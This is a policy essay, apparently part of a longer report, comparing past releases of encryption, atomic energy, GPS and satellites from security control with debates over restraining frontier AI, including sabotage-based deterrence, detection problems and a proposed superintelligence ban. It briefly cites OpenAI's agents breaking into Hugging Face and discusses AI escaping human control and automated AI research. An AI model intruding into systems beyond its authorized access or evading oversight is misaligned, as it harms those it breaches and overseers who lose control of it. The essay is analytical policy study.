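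A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and on May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The court held in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that programmers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express ideas, and that the license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. American courts rarely allow such rules. The judges objected especially to officials' "boundless discretion". An official could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, an application that went to the president had no deadline, and no court could review the result.

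The decision never became settled law. The court withdrew it in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing and then, according to Diffie and Landau, persuaded the court to declare the case moot. Other judges had disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw an encryption program as expression or as a working device.

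### The reversal of 1999 and 2000

By 1999 the administration was also losing support in Congress and abroad. Five House committees had approved versions of the SAFE bill, which its sponsors meant to free most encryption exports, although the armed services and intelligence committees had made their versions much stricter. In December 1998, American negotiators had persuaded 32 other countries to agree to new controls on mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which several of them had not restricted before. Then Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network. Many concluded that it spied on their companies, and their governments now wanted strong encryption as protection from the United States.

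On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that it would stop using key length as the main test for encryption exports. Attorney General Janet Reno admitted that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, denied that the White House had overruled the security agencies. In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre said that defense and intelligence officials had written the first draft of the new policy. He said his department was the country's largest user of computer networks and needed strong encryption itself. It would also have to develop new tools for intelligence work, but "we were going to have to do that anyway".

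The Bureau of Export Administration published the final rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, on January 14, 2000. It let companies export encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses, and retail products to governments as well. Companies still had to submit each product for a technical review and report many of their sales, and they could not export to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The rule also freed most publicly available source code.

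Foreign governments still needed an American license to buy many of the specialized products. When a reporter asked in September why the administration wanted to keep that restriction, Hamre answered, "Because we insisted on it." Diffie and Landau call the result a clever compromise, because national communications systems were the main target of American interception. The European Union freed its own encryption trade in June 2000, and within months the United States stopped distinguishing between government and private buyers in 23 friendly countries.

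### What moved the security agencies

In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999), McCullagh asked why generals and police chiefs had given in after warning about encryption for most of a decade. The SAFE bill alone could not explain the reversal, because senators could have blocked the bill and Clinton had threatened a veto. Vice President Gore was running for president and wanted support in Silicon Valley, but McCullagh thought technology executives cared more about other issues.

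Commercial demand seems to have been the main reason the old policy became untenable. A ban on exporting encryption cost American companies almost nothing in 1950, but by the late 1990s it threatened Internet commerce and the world's largest software industry. Demand also came from inside the government, because the armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products. Companies would not put strong security into those products while they had to design them for export.

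At least in 1996, the threat of foreign supply of encryption mattered more than the actual supply. Foreign supply became a more serious concern as free software spread, because programmers anywhere could add encryption to an American program that had been exported without it. It also explains the last step, since the American change of July 2000 was a direct response to the European one.

The courts probably had a narrower effect, mainly on the new rule's special treatment of public source code. That treatment fits Bernstein's complaint, and the appeals court ruled four months before the government changed course. But he had challenged restrictions on source code, while most of the trade was in finished products. The government could also have kept fighting the case.

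None of this shows why the agencies agreed to the change instead of resisting until they lost. Hamre said they could adapt. An official in his position would naturally describe a defeat as a deliberate choice, but other evidence supports him. As early as 1993, William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, had said that controlling mass-market computers was impractical and that "our job is to adapt". The agencies also kept the terms they valued most, which let them examine each product, follow where it went and refuse many sales to the governments they spied on.

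The best evidence that the agencies had accepted the looser rules on encryption is from 2001. Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* describes how Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption after the attacks. If the agencies had only lost a political fight, this was the ideal time to reopen it, but the Bush administration did not support Gregg and he dropped the idea within weeks. The NSA had approved the rules of 2000 knowing it would be unable to read some encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had adapted in part by spending about $250 million a year on efforts that included getting companies to make their products easier to exploit.

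Diffie and Landau add that the intelligence agencies had become less committed to the controls. Officials publicly cited terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles to defend the policy, because they could not easily mention spying on friendly countries. Their proposals then came to serve the police, who read particular suspects' messages under court orders, better than the NSA, which wanted to search everyone's messages.

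### Atomic energy, GPS and satellites

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly on atomic energy. A new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb program and owned all the material that could fuel a weapon, and no company could own a power reactor. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with the world. Equipment makers wanted the business, and many politicians feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would lead in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under license. Its main opponents in Congress wanted public utilities to benefit instead of private ones, and were not worried about secrecy. Weapon designs stayed secret, and the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

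The Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of military satellites, gave civilians a deliberately inaccurate signal. This policy, called "selective availability," could throw civilian receivers off by up to about 100 meters, while military receivers used an encrypted signal without the error. The policy worked badly. During the Gulf War, the Pentagon had to switch the error off because its own troops were using civilian receivers. Later the Coast Guard, another part of the government, broadcast corrections that removed most of the error near American shores.

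In 1996 Clinton announced that he intended to end selective availability within ten years, to give the military time to prepare. He ended it on May 1, 2000, after the military had shown it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without affecting the rest of the world. Civilian receivers became about ten times as accurate overnight.

The United States loosened export controls on commercial communications satellites, tightened them, and then loosened them again. Between 1992 and 1996, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton moved the satellites from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control, as manufacturers wanted. In 1998 newspapers reported that American engineers had helped Chinese investigators find out why a rocket carrying an American satellite had crashed. Members of Congress feared that the advice had also improved Chinese missiles, and they put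 satellites back under the State Department from March 1999. American manufacturers complained of losing sales to European rivals, some of which advertised satellites free of controlled American parts. Congress relented in a law that took effect in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department the following year, though exports to China remained forbidden.

| Technology | Who pushed for release | Who resisted | Years taken | What the security side kept | Did the release reverse? |
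|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Software companies, privacy groups, members of Congress | NSA, Justice Department | 8 (1992–2000) | Technical reviews, sales reports, licenses for many foreign governments | No, not even after September 11 |
| Atomic energy | Eisenhower, equipment makers, private utilities | Mostly supporters of public power | 8 (1946–1954) | Weapons, secrecy, ownership of fuel until 1964 | Not at home, but Congress tightened exports in 1978 |
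| GPS | Civilian users, receiver makers | Defense Department | 4 (1996–2000) | Encrypted military signal, regional denial | No, and newer satellites lack the feature |
| Satellites | Manufacturers | State and Defense Departments, later Congress | 4 (1992–1996), then 15 (1999–2014) | Ban on exports to China, control of military satellites | Yes, in 1999, then partly released again |

The years for encryption are counted from the 40-bit deal, and those for GPS from Clinton's announcement. Congress could put satellites back under security control because a few companies built them one at a time, and officials could check each sale. Strong encryption, by contrast, was already on millions of computers around the world by September 2001. AI models that anyone can download are more like encryption, while those that run only on their developers' servers are like satellites because the government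 can still restrict them after release, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two.

### Release is not restraint

Every one of these releases led to wider use and more commerce. Online shops came to depend on strong encryption, and drivers on accurate GPS. Companies built dozens of power reactors after 1954. In none of these cases was the aim to have less of the technology. A government can choose desecuritization and restraint independently, because desecuritization changes who makes decisions about a technology and under what rules, while restraint means building less of it or building it more slowly.

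The rules on encryption, GPS and satellites were all access controls, so lifting them could hardly have done anything except widen access. This limits what the comparison can prove. Atomic energy is a more useful test because the 1946 law also limited development by keeping private companies out. The law did not produce restraint overall, since the government kept others from building reactors while it built bombs as fast as it could. The American stockpile grew from about ten weapons in 1946 to more than 1,000 in 1953.

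The later history of atomic energy complicates the lesson, though. The 1954 Act required a license for each reactor, so a public authority could refuse one. From the late 1960s, local residents and environmental groups used license hearings and lawsuits to demand stricter safety rules. Regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs, slow growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island contributed heavily to that gap. Still, ordinary politics restrained nuclear power more than the security institutions had restrained nuclear weapons. This was possible because Congress had replaced the government's monopoly with a licensing system instead of simply ending it.

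The spread of civilian technology also harmed security. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had provided its heavy water. Congress responded by tightening controls on nuclear exports.

These cases don't suggest that companies would stop training stronger models if American officials stopped treating frontier AI as a national security matter. Companies would have fewer rules to follow and more countries to sell to. The United States has no law that would then require a license to develop AI, as the 1954 Act did for reactors. An agreement with China might be easier to reach if officials on both sides felt less threatened, but the two governments would still have to negotiate and enforce it.

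The change could also weaken legal tools that a halt would need. An international halt would have to keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join and track the chips other countries already had. Export-control offices and intelligence agencies now do much of that work under laws that rest on national security. Clinton's encryption controls depended on a declared national emergency because the ordinary export statute had lapsed in 1994. Congress passed a permanent export-control law in 2018, so chip controls no longer depend on an emergency, but the law still ties them mainly to national security and foreign policy. Officials who had stopped seeing AI as a security matter would find it harder to justify keeping the controls, even if a halt required them.

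This argument for keeping the security framing is weaker than it may seem. Security institutions mostly use these tools to stay ahead of rivals, and export law can't stop a company from training a model in its own country. Governments can also transfer strong powers to a civilian department, as Clinton did in 1996 when he moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department but kept the Defense Department's review. Advocates of a halt therefore have more reason to care whether a law lets a public authority refuse a training run than whether people call AI a security matter.

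Such a law would have to survive in court, and Bernstein's case suggests how to write it. The judges objected that the encryption rules had vague standards, no firm deadline and no appeal to a court, so legislators would be wise to set clear standards and a deadline, and to allow appeals. A limit on training might also be easier to defend than the encryption rules were, since it would restrict the use of computers rather than the publication of ideas. It is less clear whether the government could forbid a company to publish a finished model. Bernstein's case concerned source code, which programmers write for one another to read. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, so the ruling may not protect their publication.

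## Could national security institutions come to favor restraint?

A law that lets a public authority refuse a training run is of little use if the run goes undetected. A civilian regulator could inspect the known American laboratories, but it would need satellites, spies and enforcement power to find and stop a hidden project abroad. Defense ministries and intelligence agencies have those means, so an international halt would probably depend on them, though they have so far used their powers mostly to stay ahead of rivals.

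### Reasons of their own

Security institutions could want restraint without caring about humanity in general, because armed forces depend on command and no one commands an AI system that has escaped control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) fits this loss of control into officials' ordinary methods, although Wæver's account of security suggests that they will see it as an accident. The report uses a standard formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. A threat normally comes from an actor with intentions and capabilities, who exploits a vulnerability. With very capable AI, threat and vulnerability can merge, because weak oversight may turn the system itself into the threat. An official using this formula could therefore classify a runaway AI system as a threat, as they would a foreign army.

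The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave such officials an example. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026) uses the incident to argue for stronger federal oversight. The hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies also carries the article, so people who campaign against AI are not the only ones making this argument. But the article calls for security to keep pace with innovation, not for innovation to slow down.

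The risk of theft is another reason for restraint. If Chinese spies can copy a model's weights, every stronger model that a poorly guarded laboratory builds may also strengthen China. An intelligence chief who believed this might want the laboratory to wait until it could protect the next model. But the more obvious response is to guard the model better and threaten to punish thieves, which would protect development rather than limit it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for people who work on protecting AI, recommends a national deterrence strategy that would commit the United States to sanctions and other penalties for theft or sabotage.

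In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the race to build AGI harms national security. Governments want AGI because they think it will give them power, but he argues that it would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He expects major powers to respond if an adversary is building something that might give it a decisive advantage. He proposes hard caps on the compute that developers may use to train and run AI, backed by law and by security features in the chips. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because few companies make the most advanced chips.

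Supporters of racing will reject Aguirre's first claim because they expect to keep control of what they build. His second claim, which resembles Katzke and Futerman's warning of a preemptive attack, is harder for them to dismiss, because a rival can fear American superintelligence even if American engineers can control it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a policy on states' fear of a rival's superintelligence. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could design weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might find a way to defeat their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and they can't rely on a promise that the owner will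 use it peacefully.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the deterrence strategy, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals also have the means to stop a bid for dominance. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. A rival could start by spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. Because every state knows this, none makes an open bid for dominance. This standoff is known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

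To keep the standoff from turning into war, governments would tell one another how they would respond to particular activities. They would put data centers far from cities and let rivals see what was happening inside. The activity they should most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely without people. Other development could continue. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the strategy also calls for the United States to stay competitive and to stop advanced chips from spreading. MAIM would therefore create a narrow limit on development, enforced by foreign spies and armed forces.

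In the made-up prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a country gets 7 by racing alone and 6 if both hold back. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with 3, racing becomes the worse choice once sabotage is more than 25% likely to work. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that sabotage may leave the racer little worse off than holding back would, since a state loses its program whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it. If a sabotaged racer still gets 6, it does no worse by racing than by holding back.

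Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racer would also have to spend heavily on protecting its program, leaving less for research, and would reveal its intentions to rivals, who could then respond more harshly. This makes racing less attractive, but perhaps not enough to deter a state that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds.

### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a developer might spread its training over many sites or bury a data center, and that outsiders may misjudge even a project they can see. Rendall and colleagues make the related point that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that those who proposed the sabotage strategy underrate this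 difficulty.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their policy. That is true, but it doesn't show that their policy would work. Their better answer is that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Governments have had little reason to let foreigners into their data centers, but they might do so if they feared an attack based on bad intelligence.

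Even with good intelligence, a rival still has to decide when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could tell which step crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a line and add that a line can be useful without being exact. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

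The recursion was a clearer line in 2025 than it is now. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI systems were helping to build their successors. People may drop out of the work so gradually that no one can name the day it became fully automatic. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could also take only days or weeks, which would leave a rival no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months or years.

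In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium backed by airstrikes on rogue data centers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that any scheme like MAIM assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Mazarr doubts that such a level exists. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, sabotage may never be worth the risk of war. If progress instead jumps within days, rivals will not have time to stop it.

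Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of sabotage. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that once laboratories learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes would remain as an option.

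Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for superintelligence an act of aggression and sabotaging it a form of self-defense. States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against the Nazi nuclear program and cyberattacks on the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. But none of the targeted states could have destroyed its attacker, whereas China and the United States could destroy each other.

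Nuclear deterrence relies on that ability to retaliate, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for it. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. A strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose that trying to disarm an enemy means a loss of 1, and that retaliation, if the attempt fails, means a further loss of 100. A state that is 90% sure of success would strike for a prize worth about 12, but a state that is only 10% sure would need a prize worth 910. Submarines and hidden missiles deter a first strike by lowering its chance of success. The paper finds no equivalent in a race to AGI, because it assumes the winner would dominate in every field.

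Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons of this kind because MAIM stops a project before it succeeds and doesn't depend on retaliation. This is fair, but MAIM still requires each country to be able to disrupt the other's projects for years and to leave its own open to disruption. Armed forces would find that hard to accept, though they have accepted something like it before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, which left them vulnerable to each other. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002.

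### What other security experts would do

People who reject sabotage as too dangerous don't necessarily want AI to slow down. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and disperse, hide and protect their infrastructure so that they rely less on the promise. He would also have the United States keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "restraint" to mean that the leading state doesn't use its AI to trample rivals. It describes ways to reassure them of this, and leaves aside the option of not building such AI.

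*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned from experts in AI and international relations. The experts disagree even on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security.

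Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors have reasons to hide their capabilities. The secrecy around American tests of models in 2026 fits Brundage's view better than Kreps's.

James Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive, gives security institutions a different reason for caution. He argues that AGI could give individuals and small groups weapons of mass destruction and the means to turn societies against themselves. If he is right, most officials overestimate the value of an American lead over China and underestimate the danger of a model spreading into general use. But the remedy might be tighter control over access rather than slower development.

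Inspectors can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI, so Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example through distinct hardware. That would make some kinds of arms control possible later, but a halt would have to cover civilian laboratories too.

### What keeps them from favoring restraint

Security institutions plan for the worst a rival might do, because an official who underestimates China has failed at the job, which is worse than having spent too much. The same caution ought to apply to losing control of AI, but officials can respond to that risk with measures that keep the technology, such as better monitoring, a locked facility or fewer users. Agencies usually try such measures before giving up a capability.

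National security institutions also want the capability for themselves. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review for Congress, notes that the Pentagon's strategy from that January prioritizes speed and has "Military AI Dominance" in its title. By February the department had reported 378 uses of AI. Even its responsible AI program is meant to speed up adoption within legal and ethical limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the review in its report on a defense bill, which shows that legislators were watching how the Pentagon uses AI. The auditors recommended clearer roles and a better-prepared workforce, which are sensible ways to use AI more safely but don't involve building less of it.

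Secrecy makes it harder for critics to change an agency's mind. The 1969 biological weapons review drew on advice from the president's scientific advisers and papers from an outside biologist. The hacking test that now decides which AI models the government reviews is classified, so few outsiders can challenge officials' conclusions from it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that respondents to the survey of security practitioners described below also worried that companies could capture their regulators because the government relies so much on the industry's expertise. An agency that can't check a laboratory's claims will find it hard to overrule that laboratory when it says the next model is safe.

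### What officials say

The best evidence that people in this field would consider restraint comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). Dozens saw at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI, and nearly half of all respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, 2026).

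These answers conflict with the fourth premise of the disarmament argument, that losing the race is worse than running it. They don't show that the Pentagon's position has changed. The respondents spoke for themselves, many had left government, and Aguirre's Future of Life Institute supported the survey. "At or above" also includes people who think the risk is barely tolerable. Still, fear of losing control has spread well beyond AI laboratories and their critics.

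Senior officials in office have sounded different. After Trump's executive order in June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the weaponization of models concerning and said companies were responsible for protecting them from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was worried about what other people might do with AI. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, which a top Pentagon official dismissed as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at the American testing center, wrote that he saw a meaningful risk because of recent progress.

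The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, made AI a major theme. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) highlights its discussion of combat and economic competition, and Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, describes China as the most prominent competitor in the assessment. More alarm about combat and competition with China would be a reason to speed up AI development.

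There is much less evidence about Chinese officials. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of superintelligence as American ones. Mazarr, however, reads most reports on Chinese views as showing that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest without a sudden moment of defeat. If so, Beijing is less likely to attack an American data center, but it also does not pose the threat that is supposed to restrain Washington. This could change quickly if an American company announced that its AI was doing research by itself.

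### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Some members of Congress have tried to use the language of emergency to justify a ban. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

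This is a far stronger development limit than Amodei's waiting period. It would apply to American laboratories whatever China did, so a legislator who accepts the disarmament argument would have to vote against it. The definition is also a problem, because AI already exceeds human ability in parts of mathematics and falls short elsewhere. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

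In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*). In securitization theory, this was a securitizing move with an unusual remedy. Sanders named a threat to the economy, society and the future of humanity, but would give the main powers to a new civilian department rather than the Pentagon.

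A senator can't declare a national emergency in the legal sense. The president can, but the main law on economic emergencies covers threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, so it suits a ban on exports much better than a ban on American research.

Voters may be more receptive to Sanders than the security institutions are. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. Many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and noise, so the results are weak evidence of support for a ban.

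Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states use sabotage to enforce a similar limit. A security official could support the ban without accepting the rest of Sanders's program, by arguing that self-improving AI is both the most likely way to lose control and the development most likely to frighten China into an attack.

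### Signs of a change

More restrictions on finished models would not show that security institutions had come to favor restraint. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey in which experts and skilled forecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction, like the export controls of June 2026, would not restrict development. Better evidence would be support for measures that required the institutions to give something up or that limited their own side.

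| Where to look | What would suggest a change | What could be mistaken for one |
|---|---|---|
| Annual threat assessments | Loss of control ranked beside China and Russia | More pages on how adversaries use AI |
| Budgets | Money for verifying a limit, including inspections of American data centers | Money for spying on Chinese laboratories |
| Talks between armed forces | Officers agree on which AI incidents require a warning and test the channel | A general statement about human control of weapons |
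| Testimony and policy | An agency supports a limit on training or on automated AI research | An agency supports tighter export controls |

Talks have progressed the most because Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September, though the people who answer it may not be officers.

A budget for verification would be stronger evidence of a shift toward restraint, because winning a race doesn't require inspecting American data centers. The work would also be useful before any agreement existed, because negotiators could then offer China terms that both sides knew how to check.

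No American security agency is known to have supported a limit on development. Casar's narrower ban could give one a chance to do so. If the armed services and intelligence committees hold hearings on it, they could ask the National Security Agency whether it could detect a foreign laboratory that had handed its research over to AI. If the agency were confident that it could, the claim that rivals could cheat undetected would be weaker. If it said it could not, it would have a reason to ask for money to develop that ability.
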